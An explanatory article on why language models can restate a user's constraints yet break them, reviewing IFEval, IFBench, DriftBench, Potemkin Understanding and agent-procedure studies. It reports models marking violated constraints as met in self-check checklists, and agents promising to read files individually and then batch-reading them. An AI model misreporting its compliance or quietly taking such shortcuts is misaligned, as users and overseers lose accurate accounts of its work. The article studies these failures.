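# Why language models restate a user's constraints correctly and still break them

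## What it means to restate a constraint and what it means to follow it

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a program that has learned from a great deal of text to continue whatever text it receives. Users usually give it constraints, which are conditions on the output beyond the task itself, such as staying under 200 words, using a table, or avoiding a certain word. Compliance means that the output meets those conditions. Models often fail to comply with constraints that they can repeat back correctly.

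Take a request with three constraints: describe the capital of France in exactly three sentences and 50 words, without the word "Paris". If the user first asks what the rules are, a model may well answer that the description needs exactly three sentences, a total of 50 words and no mention of "Paris". That restatement is right on every point. The same model may then produce this (the example is invented, the kind of failure is not):

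> The capital of France lies on the Seine, in the north of the country. Visitors come for the Louvre, the Eiffel Tower and the cafés along its boulevards. Few cities have done more to shape European art, fashion and political thought.

The description has three sentences and avoids the forbidden word, but it is only 41 words long. Knowing roughly how a model produces an answer helps explain how one model can give both answers.

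### How a model reads a prompt and writes

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words. A common name like "Paris" is usually one token, while a rare word is usually several. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer uses the vector at a token's position to compute an update, then adds the update to that vector. Researchers call these running vectors the residual stream.

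A layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions. At each token, the model computes a "query" vector *q* and compares it with a "key" vector *k* for every token so far. The weight on an earlier token is proportional to exp(*q*·*k*/√*d*), where *d* is the length of these vectors, and the weights add up to one. The model then mixes information from the tokens in those proportions and adds the result to the residual stream. Each layer runs many of these operations in parallel, called attention heads. The second part, the feed-forward layer, works on each position separately and transforms what attention has gathered there. Attention lets a rule at the top of a prompt affect a word hundreds of tokens later, either directly or through the tokens in between.

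At the last position the model converts its internal state into one score, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It then turns the logits *z* into probabilities for the next token:

p(token *i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

Here *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of token is. Decoding turns the probabilities into text. The program samples one token according to these probabilities, or takes the most likely one, then appends it to the text and runs the model again. After "The capital of France is", a model with no instructions to the contrary gives "Paris" a very high probability. A ban on the word works only if it lowers that probability enough at that step.

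In ordinary decoding, the model cannot change a token after writing it. It also has no built-in word counter. Fifty English words may be 60 or 70 tokens, and the model has to keep any running count in its internal state. Reasoning models can also draft and count in the working text they write before the final answer.

### Four abilities

Repeating a constraint is easy for a language model because the right next token is already in the prompt, and the model only has to find its place and copy. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) describes attention heads called token induction heads, which copy text verbatim. It also describes concept induction heads, which copy a word's meaning rather than its spelling and matter for translation and other copying that isn't word for word.

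Paraphrasing a constraint ("don't name the city") plausibly relies on that second route. This is a natural inference from copying and translation to users' rules. Paraphrasing is harder than repeating, because the model has to keep "exactly 50" from turning into "about 50", but everything it needs is in a few words of the prompt.

Recognising a violation is a separate task, in which the model must test a finished text against the rule. Checking for a forbidden word requires a search, while checking a word count requires counting, which the model may get wrong unless it writes the count out. Researchers study this ability mostly because they want to use models as graders. For example, *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* uses 419 hand-picked pairs of outputs to test whether a model can tell which output in each pair follows the instruction. The other output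 departs from it, sometimes in an appealing way.

Writing a text that complies is the hardest of the four to reduce to copying, because the prompt contains the rule but none of the sentences that would satisfy it. The constraint applies to the whole output, but the model writes one token at a time, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. Suppose a description of the French capital has five places where "Paris" would fit naturally, and the model avoids the word with 95% probability at each. It then avoids the word at all five only about 77% of the time. To meet the word count, the model must also end the third sentence at exactly the fiftieth word, so it has to work towards an ending while still writing that sentence.

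A small experiment shows that a rule can become harder to follow without becoming harder to state. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, took 48 prompts with a word limit and varied the limit from 50 to 800 in steps of ten. Changing "at most 600" words to "at most 610" made the model Qwen3-8B fail many of the test cases, though 610 is presumably no harder to repeat than 600.

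The best direct comparison of these abilities comes from a related problem, which is whether models can use the concepts they define. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to define and then use 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. But when a model had defined a concept correctly, it still failed 40% of the tasks of each kind that asked it to produce or edit an example. When asked whether a given example fit the concept, it was wrong a little over a quarter of the time, compared with half for random guessing. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that did not rhyme, and then correctly judged that they did not.

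The percentages do not carry over, because the models were from 2024 and early 2025, and because a definition comes from training, whereas a user's constraint is in the prompt. Mancoridis and colleagues' explanation for why the pattern looks so odd still applies. People misunderstand things in structured ways. Somebody who believes that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, for example, will both define it and write it that way. A correct definition from a person is therefore good evidence that the person can use the concept. For a model, that inference needs separate testing, and so does the inference from a correct restatement to a compliant answer.

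### How researchers score compliance

The cheapest and most repeatable way to decide whether an output follows a constraint is to use a verifier, a program that checks the rule by counting words or searching for a string. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) made this the standard approach with IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts and 25 types of constraint. The types include word and sentence counts, required and forbidden keywords, JSON output, all-lowercase text and a ban on commas. To make the prompts, the researchers attached one to three randomly chosen constraints to a base request, used a model to remove illogical combinations and vary the phrasing, and then checked and edited the results by hand.

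Even a rule that a program can check leaves decisions to the programmer, such as whether "Parisian" breaks a ban on "Paris". Zhou and colleagues describe an email that must end with "P.S. I do like the cake". If the model puts that sentence in bold, the added asterisks can make a plain string search fail. IFEval therefore has two scores. Strict scoring tests the response as it stands. Loose scoring also tests versions with the font markers, the first line or the last line removed, in every combination, and accepts the response if any version passes. This allows for an opener such as "Sure, here it is:", but it can also accept a response that breaks the rule, since cutting the first line may bring an overlong answer under its limit.

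No program can decide whether a text keeps the persona of a tour guide. For constraints like that, researchers use a judge, a second language model that reads the output and decides whether it meets each requirement. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *COMPLEXIF*, had three judges score the same responses from 14 models. Switching judges changed a model's score by 7.1 points on average, so an absolute score means little unless the judge is named. The ranking of the models hardly changed. Any two judges agreed on 94–96% of individual verdicts, but much of that agreement would arise by chance because about 90% of the items pass under any judge.

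Human raters are slower and more expensive than the judges, and they also disagree with one another, but they remain the check on the judges. In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026), human raters flagged more violations than the judge did.

*Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) explains that one widely used setup for IFEval checks a reasoning model's working text as well as its final answer. Under that setup, a model could fail for writing a reminder to itself not to write "Paris".

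The per-constraint pass rate is the average share of single constraints satisfied, while the all-constraints pass rate is the share of outputs that satisfy every constraint in the prompt. The description of the French capital above satisfies two of its three constraints, so it adds two successes out of three to the first rate and nothing to the second. The gap between the rates can be sizeable. *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) reports an IFEval run of a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, that satisfied 647 of 834 constraints (77.6%) but only 380 of 541 whole prompts (70.2%). The 187 misses fell in 161 prompts, so at least 135 of the failed answers broke exactly one constraint.

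Papers use different names for these two numbers. IFEval has instruction-level and prompt-level accuracy, and Xu and colleagues use constraint-level and task-level pass rates. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) describes the soft and hard satisfaction rates of another benchmark, FollowBench. The definitions also differ slightly. IFEval pools all constraints, so prompts with several constraints count more, while FollowBench's soft rate averages the fraction satisfied in each prompt.

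### Where models stand on IFEval

In 2023, GPT-4 followed every constraint in 76.9% of IFEval prompts under strict scoring, and Google's PaLM 2 Small did so in 43.1%. By mid-2025, the 18 models in Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) scored between 73.0 and 92.2. Scores are now close to the ceiling, and model size hardly affects them. LLM Reference's *IFEval* leaderboard for late 2026 lists LFM3-1.7B, a very small model from Liquid AI, at 96.7.

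IFBench, a later benchmark with 58 new types of constraint, gives a less flattering picture:

| Model | IFEval | IFBench | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 87.8 | 38.7 | *STAIF* |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.8 | 75.4 | Qwen |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.5 | 70.4 | Qwen |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 90.9 | 58.0 | Qwen |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.8 | 59.2 | Qwen |

The first row comes from *STAIF* (2026), a paper on training models to follow complex instructions, and the others come from model cards by Qwen, Alibaba's model-building group. Small differences between rows deserve little weight, because developers often publish one IFEval figure without specifying how they scored it. GPT-4.1, for example, gets 87.8 for whole prompts under strict scoring and 93.2 for single constraints under loose scoring. Such scoring differences are far too small to explain the drop from IFEval to IFBench. Qwen3.5-4B is within five points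 of GPT-5.2 on IFEval's older constraints but sixteen points behind on IFBench's new ones. IFEval now seems to partly measure how much practice models have had with its 25 constraints.

Rewording the familiar rules also lowers scores. Dong and colleagues wrote ten close variants of every IFEval prompt, some with changed numbers or an extra harmless request, and gave credit only if a model passed all ten. GPT-5's score fell from 95.9% on the original benchmark to about 78%, a relative drop of 18.3%. This matters to users who expect a model to follow the same rule however they phrase it. But if GPT-5 had an independent 95.9% chance of passing each variant, it would pass all ten only 66% of the time, so its failures must cluster on particular prompts.

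None of these scores shows that a model broke a rule it could state. An IFEval failure may mean that the model misread the constraint, that it could have repeated the constraint perfectly but broke it anyway, or that the verifier made a mistake. One of IFEval's 25 constraint types comes close to testing restatement, because it tells the model to repeat the request word for word before answering. But the verifier scores the repetition as just another constraint, and the model doesn't have to repeat the sentence that asks for it. A restatement test can separate these explanations. The experimenter asks the model which constraints are in force and scores that answer as well as the output from the same run. In 2026, Kruthof could still find no existing benchmark that separated restating a constraint from following it, and built DriftBench to do so.

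## Experiments that test restating and following in the same model

DriftBench tests restating and following constraints within a single conversation. A user gives a language model a brief for a research study with a list of constraints, then asks it to improve its plan over several rounds. During the conversation, a side test checks whether the model can still repeat the constraints. The December 2026 revision of the DriftBench paper, Kruthof's *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, withdraws several claims from the original, including that Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worst of the seven models.

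### How DriftBench works

The 38 briefs cover 24 fields, from astrophysics to urban planning. Each has a research objective, five to eight hard constraints and three to five banned moves. One brief is for a study of whether vaccine hesitancy in US counties predicts measles outbreaks. Its constraints include taking the measure of hesitancy from a single existing survey and leaving out counties with fewer than 10,000 residents. One of its banned moves is adding a simulation of how measles spreads.

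Kruthof gave the briefs to seven models. Anyone can download two of them, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-235B. The other five are commercial: Claude Sonnet 4.6, the Pro and Flash-Lite versions of Gemini 3.1, and GPT-5.4 along with its smaller sibling, GPT-5.4-mini. There were four conditions:

- Single-shot: the model writes its proposal in reply to one request.
- Neutral: the conversation has six turns. The user gives the brief at turn 1, writes only "Continue." at turns 2 to 5, and asks for the final proposal at turn 6.
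- Pressure: turns 2 to 5 ask for improvements instead. The user wants the idea to be "more novel and more publishable" but still feasible, then wants a clearer mechanism, then asks the model to "add one more component" to strengthen the evidence, and finally wants a tighter causal story.
- Checkpointed: the user makes the same requests, but the model also has to go back over the brief after turns 2 and 4.

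The design has two runs for every combination of brief, model and condition, or 2,128 in total, of which 2,116 produced usable scores. In every run, the system prompt (the standing instructions before the user's first message) tells the model to track the hard constraints, end every answer with a checklist of them, and refuse any refinement that would break one.

The restatement test takes place in a copy of the conversation. After each of turns 1 to 5, the model has to reproduce the objective, hard constraints and banned moves word for word. The main conversation continues without that question or its answer, so the test can't serve as a reminder.

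A judge reads the conversation and scores the final proposal's compliance from 0 to 4. A 4 means the proposal fully and explicitly respects every hard constraint. A 3 means it violates none but stretches one or handles it ambiguously. One clear violation gives a 2, two give a 1, and three or more give a 0. A pressure run counts towards the knows-but-violates rate if the model repeated at least 80% of the items after turn 5 and its final proposal scored below 4.

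### What the models repeated and what they wrote

On average, the models repeated 97.3% of the items in the last restatement test. This figure is too low because a limit of 1,024 tokens cut off most of Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers partway through the list. When Kruthof reran them with a higher limit, Gemini repeated every item. The scoring program checks only for a key phrase from each item, but regrading 304 answers to accept only exact wording changed the result for just one run.

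Compliance varied far more. The table shows the average compliance score as judged by Claude Opus 4.6, and the knows-but-violates rate as judged separately by Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

| Model | Single-shot score | Score under pressure | Knows-but-violates, Opus judge | Knows-but-violates, GPT-5.4 judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.93 | 3.92 | 7.9% | 42.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 3.89 | 3.84 | 15.8% | 68.4% |
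| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.92 | 3.75 | 25.0% | 80.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 3.73 | 3.43 | 55.4% | 95.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.87 | 3.22 | 75.0% | 98.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3.61 | 3.24 | 76.3% | 96.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.41 | 2.71 | 93.4% | 96.1% |

The two judges gave the same proposals very different rates. On average, GPT-5.4 scored compliance only about half a point lower than Opus. But under Opus almost all pressure runs score 3 or 4, and the cut-off lies between those two scores, so half a point is enough to move many runs across it. This is why Kruthof no longer names a worst model. The drop in score from single-shot to pressure depends much less on the judge. It averages about a third of a point, and the judges differ on its size by at most 0.18 points for any model.

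The knows-but-violates rate also includes failures that pressure didn't cause. About a third of single-shot proposals, which were made without pressure, scored below 4, compared with 53% under pressure.

For GPT-5.4 and Flash-Lite, Kruthof also had the judge score every turn. Flash-Lite's knows-but-violates rate was 42.1% after turn 1, 78.9% after turn 2, when the user first asked for more novelty, and 86.8% by turn 5. GPT-5.4's rate never went above 21.1%. Restatement stayed almost perfect throughout. Most of Flash-Lite's increase came with the first request for a change, whereas a model slowly losing track of the brief would be expected to show a steadier rise. However, this result comes from one model and 38 conversations.

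In one pressure run on the measles brief, Flash-Lite wrote at turn 1 that it would leave out counties with fewer than 1,000 residents, when the brief had said 10,000. The wrong number stayed in the plan to the end, and the final checklist gave the threshold as 1,000 and marked the constraint as met. But after turn 5, the model repeated all six hard constraints exactly, including the 10,000 threshold.

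This is an imperfect example of a model knowing a constraint and violating it. The mistake came before the user had applied any pressure. In the restatement tests after turns 2 and 4, the model gave the number as 1,000, so its own earlier text was probably competing with the brief as a source to copy from. The judge gave the proposal a 3 for ambiguous handling, but Opus found a clear violation of the county limit when it checked the same proposal one constraint at a time.

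### How many of these are real violations?

"Knows but violates" is a strong name for most of what the Opus judge found. Of the runs that counted towards the rate under that judge, 91.1% scored exactly 3, which the scale defines as violating no hard constraint. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, about a third of the counted runs contained a clear violation. A GPT-5.4 judge with a more sceptical prompt found clear violations in 87% of a sample of counted runs, but also in more than half of single-shot proposals.

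The overall scores and the checks of individual constraints also partly disagree. When Opus checked one constraint at a time, it marked 6.2% of the constraints in Claude Sonnet 4.6's pressure runs as stretched or violated. No brief has more than eight hard constraints, so those failures can affect at most half of the runs. Yet Opus's overall scores put 75% of Sonnet's runs below 4. Some of the runs in the table seem to have scored below 4 because of a general impression rather than a problem with a specific constraint.

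Kruthof also wrote programs to check the 104 of the 234 constraints that contain a testable number. Where a proposal gave a value to test, the programs flagged 0.5% of cases, while the judge marked 3.9% as stretched or violated. Blatant numerical violations seem to be rare in these proposals. However, the programs can only test values that a proposal states, so they can miss a plan that exceeds its budget but doesn't state its total cost.

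Human ratings support the opposite conclusion. Four people, including Kruthof, rated proposals from 109 of the runs, with three ratings for each. Based on the median rating for each constraint, they found at least one clear violation in 7.7% of single-shot runs (2 of 26), 21.4% of neutral runs (3 of 14) and 36.6% of pressure runs (15 of 41). Of the 486 constraints that both the human raters and the one-at-a-time judge assessed, the raters marked 27 as violated and the judge marked none.

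The three raters disagreed widely, flagging 31, 46 and 86 violations in one set of 55 runs. The judge also read the closing checklist, which the raters didn't see, and a model's assurance that it met every constraint may have swayed the judge. Still, nearly every run passed the restatement test, so 36.6% is probably the best estimate of how often, when a user kept asking for improvements, these models clearly broke a rule they could repeat. With only 41 runs, the true figure could be anywhere from about a quarter to a half.

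### Is the model just obeying the latest request?

DriftBench places little demand on memory, because the brief stays in the conversation and even the longest conversation took up only 6.3% of what the model could read at once. A model that "knows" the constraints has shown that it can find and copy them. Kruthof accepts that the test measures whether a constraint is available when someone asks for it, not how much it influences the model while it writes the proposal.

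A bigger worry is that the user's later messages are instructions too. A model that adds a component when the user asks for one is doing what it should. DriftBench also scores proposals for needless complexity, and all seven models score worse under pressure, but much of this may be because they are doing what the user asked.

The drop in compliance is harder to explain that way. The user never asks the model to give up a constraint, and the system prompt tells it to refuse any request that would require this. GPT-5.4's results also show that a model can satisfy both the requests and the constraints. Under pressure, its proposals became more complex by about one point on a four-point scale, while its compliance score barely changed (3.93 and 3.92).

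Kruthof replies that if models were just deferring to the latest message, they should all fail about equally, but their failure rates on identical prompts range from 7.9% to 93.4%. This reply is weaker than it looks, because models could easily differ in how strongly they favour the latest message, and that alone would produce a wide range. Kruthof does concede in the paper's limitations that deference may explain part of the effect.

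The neutral condition, in which the user wrote only "Continue.", is better evidence. Llama's knows-but-violates rate was still 52.6% under the Opus judge, so many of its failures did not require a competing request, although even "Continue." may invite a model to elaborate, according to the paper. The failures also do not seem to depend on the exact wording of the pressure. When the user asked for more rigour instead of more novelty, the rate was 18.2% for GPT-5.4, 50.0% for Flash-Lite and 95.2% for Sonnet, though the GPT-5.4 and Sonnet figures are based on about twenty runs each. Randomness in sampling does not explain the failures, since Flash-Lite's rate was slightly higher at a lower temperature (82.9%) than at the original temperature.

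Across all conditions, the judge marked 19.8% of checks on resource limits, such as budgets, as stretched or violated, but only 2.5% of checks on prohibitions. This would make sense if every added component uses money or time, while a ban on a particular method remains easy to follow. The result is tentative because the briefs contain just seven resource limits and a language model sorted the constraints into types. The data also don't show that pressure affects some types more than others.

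In a small follow-up with ten software briefs, Flash-Lite's knows-but-violates rate was 80%, close to its rate on research proposals. But it also fell short in 19 of 20 single-shot baseline runs, so the later requests had not caused the problem. No software run scored below 3.

### Checkpoints, warnings and checklists

If models broke constraints because they had lost track of them, going back over the brief should help. When models did this in the checkpointed condition, Qwen's knows-but-violates rate fell from 55.4% to 36.0%. The rate fell much less for Llama (93.4% to 92.1%) and Flash-Lite (76.3% to 72.4%), and Gemini Pro's stayed at 25.0%.

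Sonnet's result depends on which runs one counts. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, its rate fell from 98.7% to 86.8%. However, Sonnet often reached its answer length limit, which cut off its final proposal. Among runs with complete proposals, the rate fell from 26 out of 26 under pressure to 11 out of 20 with checkpoints. This is a large improvement, but more than half of the runs with checkpoints still fell short of full compliance.

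Kruthof also tested warnings more specific than a general reminder. GPT-5.4-mini monitored four of the models and, when it classified a proposal as a clear violation of a constraint, inserted a warning naming that constraint before the next turn. Flash-Lite's rate dropped from 76.3% to 50.0%, while the rates for Sonnet, Llama and Qwen did not detectably change. The monitor may have flagged the wrong things, so this doesn't prove that correct warnings have no effect on those three models.

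The checklist at the end of each answer was meant to make the model check its own work. In 4,658 checks of the five commercial models under the pressure and checkpointed conditions, the one-at-a-time judge found 282 cases where the final proposal stretched or violated a constraint. In 229 of these cases, the constraint appeared in the model's final checklist. The model marked it as met in 223 of them, sometimes with a hedge, and gave no verdict in the other six.

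In 4,052 opportunities, the models also never flagged a constraint they had met. A checklist that always comes out positive doesn't show whether a model complied. The models were most likely filling in an expected format, copying each constraint from the brief and writing "Yes" after it.

Not all 223 positive entries can be counted as false claims, though. Kruthof had Opus recheck 50 of the 282 cases without seeing the first verdict. It found that the proposal broke the constraint in 6, did not break it in 19, and was unclear in 25. Often the model had claimed to meet a budget without giving a breakdown that anyone could check, which is not much better for a user than a false claim.

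### Earlier evidence from MultiTurnInstruct

Before DriftBench, Han (2025) tried to rule out forgetting in *Can Language Models Follow Multiple Turns of Entangled Instructions?* The paper introduced MultiTurnInstruct, a set of about 1,100 conversations in which a correct answer depends on earlier messages. In one of the nine tasks, the model has to repeat a particular earlier instruction, such as the third. Other tasks require it to keep a secret, recommend recipes that suit a diet the user mentioned at the start, or carry out commands only if they don't conflict with more important ones.

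The repetition task uses BLEU, a measure from machine translation that compares the model's text with a reference text. In its standard form, it calculates the share of the model's single words, pairs, triples and four-word sequences that also occur in the reference (*p*₁ to *p*₄), and combines them:

BLEU = *b* × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^¼

The factor *b* lowers the score if the model's text is shorter than the reference, and is 1 otherwise. A word-for-word copy scores 1. GPT-4o averaged 0.821 and got a perfect score on 61% of the items.

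BLEU is only a rough guide to whether a restatement is right. A faithful paraphrase can get a low score, and so can an exact copy with a polite introduction. But leaving "not" out of a long instruction reverses its meaning and barely lowers the score. GPT-4o's scores suggest that it could usually find and copy the instruction, but they don't show that the other 39% of its answers were correct.

Han found that the GPT models repeated instructions especially well but were worse at keeping private information out of their replies. GPT-4o's scores on five of the nine tasks also fell as conversations grew longer. Han attributes this decline mainly to a failure to track and apply the instructions, since the model could evidently still retrieve them, and illustrates the failure with attention maps from two failed conversations.

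The argument is plausible but has a gap that DriftBench closes. Han scored repeating and following as separate tasks and did not pair them run by run, although the repetition items reuse conversations from the other tasks. It is therefore impossible to tell how often GPT-4o leaked a secret in a conversation where it could have repeated the request to keep it. Several tasks also require more than following a rule. In one, the model has to work out later terms of a mathematical sequence from earlier ones, and it can fail by making an arithmetic mistake.

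### Defining a rule and misapplying it

Mancoridis and colleagues, in their work on "potemkin understanding", test the two abilities on the same concepts. They report a 40% failure rate for producing examples, counting only concepts that the same model had defined correctly.

Mancoridis and colleagues also formally define when a correct definition should count as evidence of understanding. Let *X* be all the texts relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples of a haiku. An interpretation is a function *f* that labels each text in *X* as valid (1) or invalid (0), and *f*\* is the correct one. Let *F*ₕ be the set of interpretations that people hold. A "keystone" is a minimal set of questions *S* such that any *f* in *F*ₕ that agrees with *f*\* on *S* agrees with it on all of *X*.

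Exams for people rely on such questions because anyone who answers them correctly has understood the concept. But a language model may have an interpretation outside *F*ₕ that agrees with *f*\* on every keystone question and differs elsewhere. A user who relies on a correct restatement of a constraint is treating the restatement as a keystone.

The generation tasks tested concepts together with constraints like those a user might set. For literary techniques, each prompt added three random constraints, on theme, form and vocabulary. A model might have to write an example of the technique that is about friendship, uses dialogue and includes the word "gravity". In game theory, it might have to construct a three-by-three payoff table with an exact number of outcomes that meet a given condition. Some failures may therefore come from the added constraints or difficult arithmetic rather than a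 poor grasp of the concept.

The detailed results fit this suspicion. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2-VL failed every game-theory generation task that counted, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed none of those on psychological biases. Each model wrote only one example per concept, so each figure for one model in one field rests on at most about a dozen answers. The overall rate of 40% is more reliable, but it averages over very different tasks.

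A second experiment tested whether the models agreed with themselves. A model wrote an example or a deliberate non-example of a concept, then judged in a separate conversation which of the two it was. Without the paper's scaling, which doubles the error rates, the models contradicted themselves in about 11% of cases. GPT-4o did so in 32% and the reasoning model o3-mini in under 2%. Consistency did not guarantee correct use, since DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, contradicted itself less often than DeepSeek-V3 but failed more of the editing tasks (52% against 36%).

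*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises the paper on the grounds that people often memorise definitions they cannot apply. If so, a definition is not a keystone even for humans. The post also criticises the lack of a human comparison group, the use of Reddit posts as test material, and the doubling of error rates, which makes the results look worse.

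The missing comparison group is the most serious of these problems. Without it, the claim that no human would show this pattern rests on the researchers' judgement and a selection of striking examples. Mancoridis and colleagues partly answer the point about definitions. They simulated a stricter test, in which a model had to define a concept and classify several examples correctly to get credit for understanding it. Its performance on further examples improved only modestly.

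The post is right that the paper doubled the error rates for classification, where guessing would be right half the time, but the paper did not double those for generating and editing. The post halves all three, so it gives failure rates of about 20% for generating and editing instead of the correct 40%.

The gap between knowing and applying also varies between benchmarks, so a large gap on one is weak evidence of a large gap on another. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) tests whether models can use what they know about other people's mental states. On the SimpleToM benchmark, a Llama model identified the mental state in 99.4% of cases but got only 27.5% right when it had to apply that knowledge to questions about behaviour. On OpenToM, the models' gaps ranged from about zero to 8.5 percentage points, and on a third benchmark, Qwen did better at one of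 the applied tasks.

### Promising to follow a procedure

Agents, models that can open files and run programs, can be tested differently because a log records what they do. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) asked models to follow a procedure, such as reading 50 files one at a time, and compared their promises with the log, so no judge had to decide whether they complied. Unlike the restatements in DriftBench, the promises stay in the conversation, where the model can read them as it works.

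Under the default wording, six models from 2024 and 2025 agreed to the procedure in at least 90% of sessions but followed it in none of the 60. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed in all ten of its sessions and each time read the files in a batch instead.

It is unclear how much of this is disobedience, because the paper gives the default wording as just "check these files". The task description says to read each file individually, so the models may have seen both. When the prompt explicitly banned reading in batches, compliance rose to 90% or more for four of the six models, including 100% for Claude Sonnet 4. It was 10% for Llama 3.3 70B and still 0% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's result is more worrying than the zeros under the vague default wording because the ban was explicit.

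Compliance also depended heavily on the procedure. When the prompt asked the models to record a reason for each decision, they did so in 97% of sessions. When they had to find and mask personal data before analysing a document, they did so in only 4%. The masking task had no batch-reading tool, so that kind of shortcut can't have been the reason. In the file-reading task, removing the batch tool raised compliance from 0% to 74.7%, which is not surprising because the tool was the main way of breaking the rule.

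Shin attributes the pattern to how developers train models. If people reward a model for text that reads well and never check the log, a model that follows the procedure earns the same reward as one that only claims to. Such a reward doesn't favor following the procedure, but that doesn't show that training will produce a model that only claims to follow it. The paper nonetheless presents the argument as a theorem that the gap between claims and behavior is inevitable. The experiments can't test this explanation because they didn't vary whether training rewarded following the procedure. One result also fits it poorly, since telling the models that the deadline was tomorrow, which should encourage shortcuts, raised Claude Sonnet 4's compliance from 0% to 100%.

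A promise also differs from a restatement. "Yes, I will read each file individually" repeats the rule, but assistants normally agree to instructions, and the model writes the sentence before it has chosen any action. Shin found that people could not tell from the models' text alone whether they had followed the procedure. For each of 15 sessions in which the model had complied, a majority of the nine raters failed to recognise that it had. But the failure was easy to correct once someone had noticed it. In a separate experiment, a single message pointing out the mistake led to compliance in all 30 sessions.

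## Length and other rules about the whole text

In Shin's experiments, a model wrote in one sentence that it would read 50 files one at a time, and then had to follow that rule 50 times. Rules about a whole text are also easier to state than to follow. A model can repeat "at most 200 words" in a handful of tokens, but everything it writes afterwards counts towards the limit. Length is the easiest such rule to study, because a program can check it and an experimenter can set it to any value.

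### What compliance requires at each token

Imagine an ideal writer who writes just as the model would without the constraint, except that the finished text always complies. Call the constraint *C*, the text so far *s* (including the prompt), and a candidate for the next token *v*. By the definition of conditional probability, this writer chooses *v* with probability

p(*v* | *s*, *C*) = p(*v* and *C* | *s*) / p(*C* | *s*)

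The probability of getting both *v* and a compliant text is the probability of *v* times the probability of compliance once *v* is in place. This gives

p(*v* | *s*, *C*) = p(*v* | *s*) × p(*C* | *s*, *v*) / p(*C* | *s*)

The denominator is the same for every candidate token, so it only makes the probabilities add up to one. The ideal writer therefore picks each token with probability proportional to the product of two factors: how likely the token is without the constraint, and how likely the finished text is to comply if it continues with that token. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) derives the formula for texts that have to fit a formal grammar, and *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) gives a short proof of it. The derivation doesn't depend on what the constraint is, so it covers word counts too.

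Suppose the limit is 50 words and the model has written 45 (the numbers are invented). Without the limit, the next token would be "and" with a probability of 30% and a full stop with a probability of 20%. After a full stop the text can end, so it has a 95% chance of complying. After "and" comes another clause, which usually runs past the limit, so the chance is 10%. Multiplying each token's probability by its chance of complying gives 0.19 for the full stop and 0.03 for "and". The ideal writer therefore prefers the full stop by about six to one, although "and" was more likely without the limit.

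The model can restate the rule without such a forecast, because copying "50" from the prompt is right however the rest of the answer turns out. It needs the first factor but doesn't have to estimate the second.

A language model reads the rule in the prompt and produces one set of probabilities for the next token, without working out the two factors separately. Training has pushed these probabilities more or less close to the ideal ones. If they matched exactly, the model would comply every time, so writing one token at a time does not in principle prevent compliance. But the second factor is a sum over every way the text might continue, which is far too many to enumerate, and the model has to approximate that sum in a single pass through its layers.

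A bad approximation is damaging because the model cannot go back and edit. People who overshoot a word limit cut something, but in a model's ordinary output, a long-winded second sentence stays, uses up part of the limit, and becomes context for every later token. If the answer opens with "There are seven reasons", the most likely continuation is to give all seven, even if the limit is 50 words. Once the text has permanently broken the rule, the second factor is zero for every candidate, so the formula can no longer distinguish between them.

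Rules differ in when the model breaks them. It breaks a ban on a word at a single token. It breaks a maximum length when the text crosses the limit, though the choice that made this hard to avoid may have come several sentences earlier. It can break a minimum length only by writing the special token that ends its output. It can break "exactly 50 words" either by running over or by stopping early.

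Other rules about the whole text, such as mentioning each guest once or keeping a plan within a budget, also involve running totals. DriftBench tentatively found that models had more trouble with resource limits than with prohibitions, which would fit with the idea that running totals need more foresight.

### How small risks add up

Even a tiny risk at each token becomes large over a long text. If each token has a probability *r* of breaking the rule, then *n* tokens break it at least once with probability

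1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ

If a model has a 0.1% chance of making an error at each token, a 20-token restatement goes wrong about 2% of the time and a 1,000-token answer about 63% of the time. To bring the longer answer's error rate down to 1%, the model would need a risk of about 0.001% per token, a hundred times lower. A model could therefore restate a rule correctly almost every time and still break it in most long answers, even if it is equally reliable per token in both.

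This calculation assumes that every token carries the same risk and that the risks are independent, but neither is true of real text. Most tokens carry almost no risk and a few carry a lot, because a forbidden word is likely only where it would fit. The risk also depends on what the model has already written. A banned word that has appeared once is in the context and may well appear again, while a model that has written a long first paragraph can still shorten the second. A risk per token hardly makes sense for a maximum length, since no token among the first hundred words can break a 200-word limit on its own.

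Prompts also differ in risk. Suppose half of all prompts carry no risk and the other half carry a 0.2% risk of failure per token. The average is still 0.1%, but only 43% of the 1,000-token answers now fail. GPT-5's failures on Dong and colleagues' reworded prompts were clustered in this way. A failure that recurs whenever the model answers the same prompt also suggests that risk varies by prompt.

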